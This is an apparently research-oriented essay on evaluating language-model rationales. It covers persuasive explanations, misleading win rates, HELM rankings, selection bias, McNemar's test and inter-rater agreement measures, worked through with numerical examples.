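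T5-Large was the most accurate model, answering 67.0% of the StrategyQA questions correctly compared with GPT-3's 60.0%, but only 15.1% of its rationales were useful to people, compared with 20.3% of GPT-3's. Joshi and colleagues did not ask people which rationales they preferred, so this is only indirect evidence about preferences. They also collected ratings of eight properties, including grammar, factual accuracy and new information, and found that no property or pair of properties was enough to predict usefulness.

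### Persuading people of wrong answers

The gap between preference and usefulness is most serious when a rationale defends a wrong answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human plausibility ratings of 200 answers to commonsense questions. The ratings shifted when people read model-written rationales for or against an answer, even though most adults can judge such answers for themselves.

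Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose questions that participants could not easily check. High school graduates judged whether answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

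The paper reports the share of correct answers each group accepted (*c*) and the share of all its judgements that were right (*a*). Half the answers were correct, so the share of incorrect answers accepted is *c* + 1 − 2*a*.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted incorrect answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
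| Full chain of thought | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their figures support when they conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of incorrect answers by 5, so accuracy improved. The full chain of thought produced the same accuracy as arguments on both sides.

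The study was also small, with each group judging at most 100 incorrect answers. The standard error of a difference between two groups is therefore about 7 points, so the 5-point rise could easily be due to chance. Still, people in every group accepted about half of the incorrect answers, which is a concern.

Participants rated the full chains and their summaries least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. A comparison based on this rating alone would have placed the full chain near the bottom, although it tied for best at helping people judge the answers.

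A larger, preregistered experiment also found that explanations made people follow a model more often. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

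Marusich and colleagues expected persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy, but they found no significant difference between the explanation styles or between any style and the prediction alone (p = 0.44). People who read explanations followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, so the extra correct decisions and extra errors partly cancelled out. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and people follow 5 percentage points more of both its right and wrong predictions. They gain 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points of accuracy from the right predictions and lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 from the wrong ones, for a net gain of 2 points. The same change would reduce accuracy if the model were wrong more often than right.

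Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This would be more concerning than greater reliance alone, but a new study needs to confirm it.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in chains of thought. Those who agreed with the model and trusted it more were less likely to detect an error, so high trust ratings are poor evidence of sound reasoning. The correlation does not show that trust made people careless, since someone who misses an error has less reason to distrust the model. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Some participants ignored the explanations when they felt they already knew the topic.

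### When preference is the right measure

One can reply that a good explanation is one that people find satisfying. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite psychology research that takes this view, and use it to justify letting raters decide for themselves what counts as relevant. If the aim is a readable explanation, readers' preferences seem to be the right evidence.

Raters' preferences are good evidence under certain conditions. Suppose a publisher has two explanations of why 91 is not prime, and a mathematician has checked both. The publisher asks twelve-year-olds which is easier to follow. Their answers are good evidence because the raters resemble the eventual readers, the question matches the publisher's aim, and nobody has to use the explanation to decide whether the answer is right. If the publisher wants pupils to learn how to test other numbers, it should give them another number to test,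 because the explanation they like may not be the one that teaches them most. Kunz and colleagues similarly recommend designing ratings around a particular use.

Preference is also easier to justify as a measure of a rationale's quality when the question has no correct answer. Elaraby and colleagues had nine models choose between two arguments on a controversial topic. They kept only the 30 pairs of arguments on which all nine models agreed with the dataset's label, so crowdworkers compared different defences of the same choice. For each of the 204 pairs of rationales that passed the screening, three workers voted on which was more persuasive or whether the two were equally persuasive.

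Llama2-70B-chat ranked highest, ahead of GPT-4. The strongest predictor of persuasiveness was contrast, meaning that the rationale explained why the other argument was weaker. Length was the second strongest, but among rationales of similar length, contrast was still more common in the persuasive ones. Elaraby and colleagues note that contrast had little influence on usefulness in Joshi and colleagues' study, so a quality that persuades people in one task may not help them in another.

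They found no significant correlation between a model's persuasiveness and how often it chose the argument that human annotators had rated higher. With only seven models in the ranking, they could have missed a moderate correlation. They also showed that a model can become more persuasive without choosing better. When they asked Llama2-7B-chat for two sentences in favour of its chosen argument and two against the other, its average rank rose from 4.31 to 6.65, where higher is more persuasive. GPT-4 judged this comparison, and model judges can favour longer texts. Even if people agreed with GPT-4, a better defence of the model's choice would be no reason to trust the choice itself.

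## Why small accuracy gaps make win rates misleading

In the study by Elaraby and colleagues, all the models had made the same choice, so raters could not prefer a weaker rationale because it came with a better answer. In most comparisons, though, the two systems answer some questions differently. A rater who reads "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime" beside an argument that 91 is prime will probably choose the first, perhaps only because its answer is right. The win rate then depends on both how often each system is correct and how good its rationales are.

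These two influences are easy to confuse when the systems are almost equally accurate. A handful of items can produce a high win rate even if the rationales are equally good. Two systems can also have nearly identical accuracy while one writes clearly better rationales.

### Four kinds of item

Researchers who have an answer key can sort the items into four cells. Write p₁₁ for the share of items that both systems answer correctly, p₁₀ for the share that only system A answers correctly, p₀₁ for the share that only system B does, and p₀₀ for the share that neither does. The items in the two middle cells are discordant. The accuracy gap depends only on them:

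gap = (p₁₁ + p₁₀) − (p₁₁ + p₀₁) = p₁₀ − p₀₁

Now write w₁₁ for system A's win rate among the items that both systems answer correctly, with each tie counted as half a win, and use the same notation for the other cells. The overall win rate is a weighted sum:

win rate = p₁₁w₁₁ + p₁₀w₁₀ + p₀₁w₀₁ + p₀₀w₀₀

Suppose that raters always choose the correct answer when only one system gives it, and otherwise record a tie. Then w₁₀ is 1, w₀₁ is 0 and the other two are ½. Since the four shares add up to 1,

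win rate = p₁₀ + ½(p₁₁ + p₀₀) = ½ + ½(p₁₀ − p₀₁)

The win rate is therefore 50% plus half the accuracy gap. For example, suppose that out of 500 items, both systems get 400 right, only A gets 15 right, only B gets 5 right, and both get the other 80 wrong. A's accuracy is then 83% and B's is 81%, a gap of 2 points. The raters record 15 wins, 480 ties and 5 losses for A, so its win rate is 51%.

If the researchers drop the ties, A's win rate is 15/20, or 75%. These raters never compared the reasoning, but someone who reads that people preferred A's rationales three times out of four will expect a difference in the writing. A program with the answer key could have produced all 500 verdicts, so they add no information beyond the accuracy scores.

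If ties are dropped, the win rate under the same assumption is ½ + gap/(2*d*), where *d* is the share of discordant items. The same 2-point gap can then produce very different win rates, depending on *d*.

| Discordant items out of 500 | Only A correct | Only B correct | Ties as half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 51% | 100% |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 51% | 75% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 51% | 60% |
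| 100 | 55 | 45 | 51% | 55% |

A given accuracy gap produces the most lopsided win rate when the two systems agree on almost every question. This is a particular risk when developers compare two versions of the same model, which tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

Real raters usually do compare the reasoning. Suppose they still choose the correct answer on the 20 discordant items, but prefer A's rationale 60% of the time when both answers are right.

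| Cell | Share of items | A's win rate in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 80% | 60% | 48 points |
| Only A correct | 3% | 100% | 3 points |
| Only B correct | 1% | 0% | 0 points |
| Neither correct | 16% | 50% | 8 points |
| All | 100% | | 59% |

The accuracy gap accounts for 1 of the 9 points by which A's win rate exceeds 50%, and the rationales account for the other 8. A's win rate would also be 59% if A were 18 points more accurate than the other system and raters considered only the answers. Readers therefore cannot tell from the overall win rate whether a system explains itself better or is right more often.

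These calculations assume that raters recognise the correct answer, which they often fail to do. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted about half of the incorrect answers. If raters choose the correct answer on a share *q* of the discordant items and the wrong one on the rest, and still tie elsewhere, the win rate becomes

½ + (q − ½) × gap

With *q* = 0.8 and a gap of 2 points, the more accurate system's win rate is 50.6%. If wrong answers come with more persuasive rationales and *q* falls below 0.5, the more accurate system will lose the comparison. Researchers can avoid guessing at *q* by reporting the verdicts separately for each cell.

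### Equal accuracy and different rationales

Kawabata and Sugawara report a case in which raters saw a difference that did not show up in accuracy. Only 19% of the correct answers in their StrategyQA sample had valid rationales, so they compared an ordinary verifier, trained to accept any solution with a correct answer, with one trained on more carefully chosen examples.

REPS, the method for choosing the examples, runs a knockout tournament. Llama-2 7B writes many solutions to a question, and eight with the correct answer enter the tournament. The same model compares their rationales in pairs, judging each pair five times with the order alternating, and the majority decides which rationale advances. The winner becomes a training example for the new verifier.

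Kawabata and Sugawara tested the verifiers by having both pick one of five solutions to each new question. On StrategyQA, the ordinary verifier's picks had the correct answer 67.10% of the time and the new verifier's 67.25%, a difference of one question out of 687. But when the authors compared 100 pairs of rationales from each dataset, they preferred the new verifier's picks in about three-fifths of them.

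| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary verifier | Accuracy, new verifier | New verifier's wins in 100 pairs | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 67.10% | 67.25% | 61 | 0.035 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.40% | 54.75% | 63 | 0.012 |
| DROP | 45.80% | 46.90% | 60 | 0.057 |

The p-values are from a sign test on the published counts. The DROP result falls just short of the usual 5% threshold, but all three results point in the same direction. Together they make 184 wins in 300 pairs. If the verifiers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 10,000 studies.

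Accuracy alone can hardly explain these preferences. If Kawabata and Sugawara had chosen only by whether the answer was correct and called a tie otherwise, the expected win rates over all the questions would have been 50.1% on StrategyQA, 51.2% on ARC-Challenge and 50.6% on DROP. However, their sample seems to have left out questions for which both verifiers picked the same solution, a rule they state for a larger comparison judged by GPT-4.

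Excluding identical picks removes pairs that would certainly tie, which magnifies any difference among the rest. If the verifiers picked different solutions for half of the ARC-Challenge questions, the accuracy gap of 2.35 points would double to 4.7 among the pairs compared. The expected win rate from answers alone would then be about 52%, still far below 63%. The exclusion matters more for how we interpret the result. If half of the StrategyQA picks were also identical, counting them as ties would reduce the win rate from 61% to 55.5%, so a user would get a better rationale from the new verifier less often than the reported rate suggests.

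Some pairs did contain different answers. One StrategyQA question asked whether Disney is associated with Los Angeles County. The new verifier picked a rationale that said yes because Disney has theme parks there. That claim is false, but the answer is right because Disney's headquarters are in Burbank, which is in the county. The ordinary verifier picked a rationale that correctly placed Disneyland in Anaheim, outside the county, but wrongly concluded that Disney has no location in Los Angeles County. A rater's verdict on this pair would depend on how much the answer counted.

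Because the verifiers were almost equally accurate on StrategyQA, each should have won about half of the pairs in which only one answer was right, pulling the overall win rate towards 50%. If 40 of the 100 pairs were of this kind, split evenly, and the authors always preferred the right answer, the new verifier would have won 20 of them. The rest of its 61 wins would then have come from the other 60 pairs, of which it would have won 41, or 68%. Its advantage in rationales when the answers were equally good may therefore have been larger than the headline figure.

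The main weakness is that Kawabata and Sugawara rated their own method. They randomised the order of the rationales, but they knew what REPS was meant to achieve and may have recognised the rationales it tends to select, possibly by their length. When they enlarged the tournament, the winning rationales became longer and the verifier trained on them became worse at finding valid ones, so the model judging the tournament seems to have favoured longer rationales.

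A separate test, which did not depend on the authors' preferences, used questions where GPT-4 had accepted only one of five rationales as valid. The new verifier identified that rationale more often than the ordinary verifier did on StrategyQA (39.0% compared with 30.1%), ARC-Challenge (53.1% compared with 38.9%) and DROP (40.9% compared with 36.0%). The preference for the new verifier's rationales therefore probably reflects a real but modest improvement in validity.

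### How often and by how much

The head-to-head win rates on the three datasets were almost the same, at 60% to 63%, but the improvement in finding valid rationales ranged from 4.9 points on DROP to 14.2 on ARC-Challenge. The two tests used different sets of solutions, so the figures need not match. More generally, a win rate is a poor guide to the size of an improvement because a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one.

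Suppose we could score every rationale from 0 to 100 for quality. Let *D* be the score of system A's rationale minus that of system B's on the same item, and suppose that *D* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If raters always prefer the rationale with the higher score, then

win rate = P(D > 0) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The formula depends only on the ratio of the average advantage to its variation between items.

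| Average advantage (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | μ/σ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 point | 1 | 84% |
| 10 points | 10 points | 1 | 84% |
| 1 point | 4 points | 0.25 | 60% |
| 10 points | 40 points | 0.25 | 60% |

A system that is slightly better on most items can win 84% of the time. Another system whose average advantage is ten times larger may win only 60% of the time because its results vary so much. If two versions of a model write very similar rationales, a minor change, such as a clearer last sentence, could produce a high win rate without making much difference to readers.

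A win rate of 61% implies that μ is about 0.28σ. Without knowing σ, we cannot tell whether μ is half a point or 10 points. To measure the size of an advantage, researchers therefore need a score for each rationale, or at least a scale that separates slight preferences from strong ones.

Careless or uncertain raters make the win rate even harder to interpret. If their errors in judging the difference are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the formula becomes Φ(μ/√(σ² + τ²)). With μ and σ both at 1 point, raising τ from 0 to √3 points lowers the win rate from 84% to 69%, even though the rationales are the same.

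Real differences need not be normal, and then a system can win most comparisons and still be worse on average. Suppose A's rationale is 1 point better on 70 items because it is slightly clearer, but 10 points worse on the other 30 because it contains a serious error. A wins 70% of the comparisons, but its average score is lower by

(30 × 10 − 70 × 1)/100 = 2.3 points

A student who cannot spot the errors would be better off with system B.

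### The mean win rate in HELM

A well-known benchmark shows what can go wrong when researchers turn scores into wins. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford researchers launched in 2022, tests models on a range of datasets called scenarios. It does not ask people to compare rationales. Its early leaderboards instead counted a win whenever one model scored higher than another on a scenario:

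mean win rate = average over scenarios of the share of other models with a lower score

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) chose win rates over average scores in *HELM Lite* because its scenarios use different measures, such as the accuracy of multiple-choice answers and the overlap between a translation and a reference text. They argue that an average of such measures has no clear meaning, while a win means the same thing on every scenario. They also acknowledge that a win rate depends on which models are compared and cannot be interpreted without knowing them.

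*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024) analysed HELM's results for 37 models. It found that the top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a smaller model, even though the top two models' own answers stayed the same.

In the paper's example, model X scores 10 on each of three scenarios, while model Y scores 12, 12 and 8. Y has the higher average and wins two of the three scenarios. The example then adds a weaker model that scores 9 on every scenario, and the table includes a second such model.

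| Model | Scores | X and Y only | One weaker model added | Two weaker models added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 10 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Y | 12, 12, 8 | 67% | 67% | 67% |

X beats each newcomer on all three scenarios, while Y loses to each of them on the third. Adding one newcomer ties X and Y, and adding two puts X ahead. Developers often release several sizes of a model with similar strengths, so *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* expects this to happen. A developer could also exploit it by submitting many slightly worse copies of a model.

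Small differences cause a separate problem, because the mean win rate counts a lead of 0.1 points as much as a lead of 30. The paper tested how stable the ranking was by repeatedly drawing 16 scenarios at random, with replacement, from HELM's original 16. Neighbouring models at the top changed places about 22% of the time. Treating the 40 datasets within the scenarios separately reduced this to 14%.

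A newer leaderboard, *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), ranks 22 models by their mean score on five scenarios instead of their mean win rate. Xu, Mai and Liang made this change because the mean win rate depends on which models are compared, and because small variations in scores can reverse ranks. To average the scores, they converted the one that ran from 1 to 10 to the 0-to-1 scale used by the others.

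The new measure shows how narrow the margins are. Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 0.679, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. But one scenario can decide the order when scores are averaged. Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's lead mainly to its high score in mathematics, and other models came first on the remaining four scenarios. The mean still combines accuracy with scores that model judges gave to conversations, the problem Liang and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

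Studies of rationales have the same problem if they average each system's win rate over several opponents. Adding a weak opponent can then change which system ranks first, even though no verdict between the leading systems has changed. System A's win rate against system B does not depend on the other opponents, so researchers should report it for the pair they care about. If raters also scored each rationale on a common scale, the average difference in scores is worth reporting too.

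### Comparing only correct answers

To keep accuracy gaps from affecting win rates, evaluators can compare rationales only on items that both systems answer correctly, where the gap is zero. *STaR* uses this method.

The win rate on these items measures w₁₁, which is often the most useful number in the four-cell table. However, it covers only the items that remain, which are likely to be easier than the ones removed. Correct answers can also come with bad reasons, so the remaining rationales may differ widely in quality.

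Pan and Pan give a formula for the effect of this kind of selection. In their notation, *C* is 1 if the model answers the original question correctly and 0 otherwise. *A* (unrelated to system A) is their test of faithfulness. It is 1 if the model gives the right new answer after the researchers change an intermediate value in the problem, and 0 otherwise.

The average of *A* over all items is E[A]. Among correctly answered items it is E[AC]/E[C], because the product AC is 1 only when both variables are 1. The selection gap is the difference between these averages:

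E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C])/E[C] = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1)

The last step uses the definition of covariance, which is positive when two variables tend to be high together, and the fact that the average of *C* is the share of correct answers. The formula holds however the model works. Selection makes no difference if *A* and *C* are uncorrelated, or if the model answers everything correctly, so that nothing is excluded.

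Pan and Pan tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company ZhipuAI, on 1,000 arithmetic problems.

| | Right after the change (A = 1) | Wrong after the change (A = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct (C = 1) | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong (C = 0) | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

Over all the problems, the model passed the faithfulness test 50.7% of the time. Among those it had originally answered correctly, it passed 299 of 515, or 58.1%. The formula gives the same difference:

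(0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515)/0.515 ≈ 0.074

This is a selection gap of 7.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 10.4. The gaps for three other models that made some mistakes ranged from 1.6 to 6.0 points, but the intervals for two of them included zero.

Difficulty explains part of the result. When a problem had only one step that the researchers could change, GLM-5.3 answered the original correctly 75% of the time and passed the faithfulness test 92% of the time. With seven such steps, it answered correctly 42% of the time and passed 32% of the time. Keeping only correct answers therefore kept more of the short problems, on which the model also passed more often. The number of steps accounted for about 43% of the gap, and Pan and Pan do not explain the rest.

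The model received the changed problem as a separate task, so *A* is close to a measure of accuracy on a second, similar problem. A model that solves one is more likely to solve the other, which makes the result less surprising. The evidence for a gap comes only from arithmetic. Pan and Pan ran the same test on logic circuits, but GLM-5.3 answered 99.5% of those correctly, so there was almost nothing to exclude and the gap was zero. They also did not collect human verdicts, so we cannot take 7.4 points as the likely bias in a comparison of rationales.

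The formula still applies to such comparisons if *C* is 1 when both systems answer correctly and *A* is the verdict, scored 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. In the earlier example with a 59% overall win rate, both systems were correct on 80% of the items and the win rate on those items was 60%, so the selection gap was 1 point.

The gap can also be large and negative. Suppose both systems answer the easier half of the items correctly and write equally good rationales for them, while system A wins 70% of the comparisons on the harder half. A's win rate is 60% overall but 50% in the restricted comparison, and the formula gives the difference as (0.25 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.5 = −0.10. Researchers who looked only at correct answers would miss A's entire advantage, which might come from sounder partial solutions to problems that neither system can finish.

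Keeping only correct answers might even change which system ranks first. Pan and Pan compared a fairly faithful hypothetical model with 39,999 others, some less faithful and some more. In 40.6% of the comparisons, the other model was less faithful but scored higher once they kept only correct answers. This assumed, however, that models that relied on their reasoning and had no shortcut reached the correct answer just 0.1% of the time. When Pan and Pan raised that figure to 5%, the share of reversals fell to 3.6%, and at 10% only three reversals remained. Such a reversal therefore seems unlikely for models that can do the task reasonably well.

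Studies follow no single rule for choosing which items to analyse. Pan and Pan examined 18 papers on chains of thought and found that the choice could vary even within a paper. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, analysed only correct chains for one dataset but a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones for another. Pan and Pan recommend using all items when the property can be measured on all of them, and otherwise stating the restriction.

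Which answers to include in a comparison of rationales depends on who will read the rationales. A publisher that prints only checked solutions can reasonably restrict the study to correct answers. A company whose users will also see wrong answers should include those, because a rationale that makes a mistake easy to spot may be more useful to them than one that makes it hard to spot. In either case, researchers can collect verdicts on all items and report w₁₁ beside the overall win rate.

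### Testing the accuracy gap itself

Researchers who want to know whether one system is more accurate do not need human verdicts. They can apply McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, to the answers. The test ignores items that both systems get right or both get wrong, since these cannot favour either system. Write *b* for the number of items that only A answers correctly and *c* for the number that only B does. If the systems are equally accurate, each discordant item is equally likely to fall on either side, and

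χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

should exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

In the example with 500 items, *b* is 15 and *c* is 5, so χ² = 100/20 = 5 and the p-value is about 0.025. The formula is an approximation, and with only 20 discordant items it is safer to use the exact version, a sign test on 15 wins and 5 losses, which gives a p-value of 0.041. These counts are reasonable evidence that A is more accurate, even though the 75% win rate was poor evidence about the rationales. The advantage is small, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 3.7 points.

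A test that treated the two sets of answers as coming from different questions would not detect this. Comparing 83% with 81% that way would give a p-value of about 0.4, because it would treat the varying difficulty of the questions as noise. McNemar's test removes that noise by comparing the systems on the same questions. It also works for any other yes/no property, such as whether a rationale is valid.

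To plan a study, researchers need to know its power, the probability that it will detect a difference of a stated size if one exists. For a gap δ and a share *d* of discordant items, the number of items needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level is approximately

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

With a gap of 2 points and 10% discordant items, this gives

n = [1.96√0.10 + 0.84√0.0996]² / 0.02² ≈ 1,960

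About 196 of those items would be discordant, roughly 118 in A's favour and 78 in B's. The number of items needed changes quickly with the size of the gap and more slowly with the share of discordant items.

| Accuracy gap | Discordant items | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4% | about 780 |
| 2 points | 10% | about 1,960 |
| 2 points | 20% | about 3,920 |
| 1 point | 10% | about 7,850 |

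Kawabata and Sugawara's verifiers differed in accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points on StrategyQA. If exactly one verifier is right on 10% of questions, confirming a gap that small would take about 350,000 questions. The study had 687, but it needed only 100 pairs of rationales to find a difference that the answers did not show.

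## Agreement between raters

Kawabata and Sugawara preferred the new verifier's rationale in 61 of 100 StrategyQA pairs. Two other raters could each have reached the same total while agreeing on only 22 pairs, because a win rate does not record which pairs a system won. A study with more than one rater should therefore also report how often the raters gave the same verdict.

### Four measures of agreement

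Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. In the earlier example with two raters, each recorded 40 wins, 35 ties and 25 losses for system A. Both recorded a win for 25 pairs, a tie for 17 and a loss for 14, so they agreed on 56 of the 100 pairs. With three or more raters, researchers can average this percentage over every pair of raters.

Even raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with the formula

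(p − e) / (1 − e)

where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse. The two coefficients differ only in how they estimate *e*.

For kappa, researchers multiply the two raters' shares for each category and add the results. In the example,

e = 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.345

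so kappa is (0.56 − 0.345)/(1 − 0.345) ≈ 0.33.

The statistician Kilem Gwet based AC1 on the idea that raters guess only when they are unsure how to classify an item. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read medical scans, gives the general formula:

e = [π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + … ] / (Q − 1)

Here *Q* is the number of available categories, and π₁, π₂ and so on are the shares of all verdicts that fall in each. In the example, *e* is 0.3275 and AC1 is 0.35. The estimate of chance agreement, *e*, is highest when raters use all the categories equally and approaches zero when they put almost all their verdicts in one.

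Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two verdicts in the study, whichever items they came from. If every disagreement counts equally, alpha in the example is 1 − 0.44/0.658 ≈ 0.33.

| Measure | Raters | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two, or an average over pairs of raters | Any | 56% |
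| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered | 0.33 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Unordered | 0.35 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, even if some ratings are missing | Unordered, ordered or numerical | 0.33 |

Alpha is convenient for crowdsourced studies, where each worker usually judges only some of the items. Gwet also developed AC2, a weighted version of AC1 for ordered categories.

Many papers describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". These labels come from Landis and Koch, who acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the labels to AC1, because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

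### How ties change the figures

A tie lies between a win and a loss, so two raters disagree less when one records a win and the other a tie than when one records a win and the other a loss. Kappa and AC1 treat these disagreements as equal, but alpha can count the first as smaller. In *ImagenHub*, Ku, Li and colleagues (2023) had people rate computer-generated images on a three-level scale. They expected alpha to be higher than Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, because alpha can treat the levels as ordered.

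In the example, 36 of the 44 disagreements are between a tie and a preference, and only 8 are between opposite preferences. Score a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, and measure each disagreement by the square of the difference. A tie against a preference then counts ¼ and opposite preferences count 1, which gives

Dₒ = (36 × ¼ + 8 × 1)/100 = 0.17

Dₑ is 0.315 on the same scale, and alpha rises from 0.33 to 0.46. A paper that reports alpha for wins, ties and losses should therefore say whether it treated them as ordered.

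Dropping ties has a larger effect. Both raters recorded a preference for 47 of the 100 pairs, and they preferred the same system in 39 of these. Agreement rises to 83% and kappa to 0.64, almost double its original value. The result usefully shows that raters who both see a difference usually agree on its direction. But the calculation leaves out more than half of the pairs, including 17 that both raters called ties.

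Offering a tie option can raise AC1 even if no rater chooses it. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of pairs and prefer each system equally often. Without a tie option, *e* is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.80. With one, *Q* becomes 3, *e* falls to 0.25 and AC1 rises to 0.87 for the same verdicts, while kappa stays at 0.80.

### High agreement with a kappa below zero

Suppose two raters check 100 rationales. They both call 90 valid, never both call one invalid, and split on the other 10, with each rater calling 5 of these invalid. They agree on 90% of the rationales, and each calls 95% valid. For kappa,

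e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05. Alpha has the same problem and is also about −0.05. For AC1, *e* is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and the result is (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.89.

| Both say valid | Both say invalid | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 90 | 2 | 8 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |

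Kappa is low because raters who call nearly every rationale valid would agree on nearly all of them by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. It is also unstable in such cases. If the raters had agreed that two of the disputed rationales were invalid, kappa would have risen to 0.29.

The same paradox occurs in clinical studies. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. For dependent personality disorder, one pair disagreed about one of 10 patients and agreed that the other nine did not have it. Their agreement was 90% and AC1 was 0.89, but kappa was 0. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, conclude that AC1 is superior.

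That conclusion goes too far for judgements of rationales. Two raters who read nothing and each mark a random 5% of rationales as invalid will agree 90.5% of the time on average. Their AC1 will be about 0.90, slightly higher than for the raters in the example. Their kappa will be about 0, which is the right score for such raters. The example also gives no evidence that its raters can recognise an invalid rationale, since whenever one rejected a rationale, the other accepted it.

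The best solution is to print the table of counts, along with percentage agreement, both coefficients and their confidence intervals. Researchers can also calculate agreement separately for each category, by dividing the verdicts on which the raters agreed by all the verdicts in that category:

valid: (2 × 90)/(2 × 90 + 10) ≈ 95%
invalid: (2 × 0)/(2 × 0 + 10) = 0%

These figures seem adequate for estimating roughly what share of rationales raters accept, but anyone who needs to find the invalid ones should repeat the exercise with a sample that contains more of them.

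In pairwise comparisons, kappa also depends on whether researchers record the system or the side each rater chose. If "valid" in the example becomes "system A is better", kappa is again −0.05. If the researchers instead record whether each rater chose the text on the left or the right, and A is on the left half of the time, the raters choose each side about equally often and kappa is 0.80, although no verdict has changed. Recording sides is better for checking whether raters respond to the same differences between texts, while recording systems is better for checking whether they can pick out the few pairs in which B wins.

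### Agreement in studies of rationales

Published values vary widely, partly because studies use different statistics. Elaraby and colleagues used alpha throughout their study of persuasiveness. Their first result, 0.53, was for the screening question about whether a rationale was well formed and not repetitive. They then disqualified workers who had failed hidden test questions, revised the guidelines and added examples. Alpha rose to 0.80 on 20 further examples and was 0.76 on the final 270 rationales. For the reason a rationale failed, alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.71.

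*SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about the positions of objects in pictures. Six annotators scored the models' reasoning from 0 to 1, with two annotators for each of 198 items. "Faithfulness" here meant that the picture supported the reasoning. The human-human figure of 0.443 is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the items, not agreement in the sense of kappa or alpha. If one rater scores three rationales 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and another scores them 0.8, 0.9 and 1, their correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score.

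*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) reports that two annotators agreed around 95% of the time on which of two answers in WikiEval the supplied Wikipedia page supported better. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time (*e* = 0.5), so the value corrected for chance would be about 0.90. There were only 50 questions, so the 95% interval for the percentage agreement is about 85% to 98%.

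| Study | What raters judged | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaraby and colleagues | Well formed and not repetitive | Alpha | 0.53, later 0.76 |
| | Explains why the other argument is weaker | Alpha | 0.82 |
| | Adds new information or a new perspective | Alpha | 0.31 |
| | Which rationale is more persuasive, or a tie | Alpha | 0.56 |
| Sousa and colleagues | Answer is correct | Spearman | 0.673 |
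| | Reasoning has support from the picture | Spearman | 0.443 |
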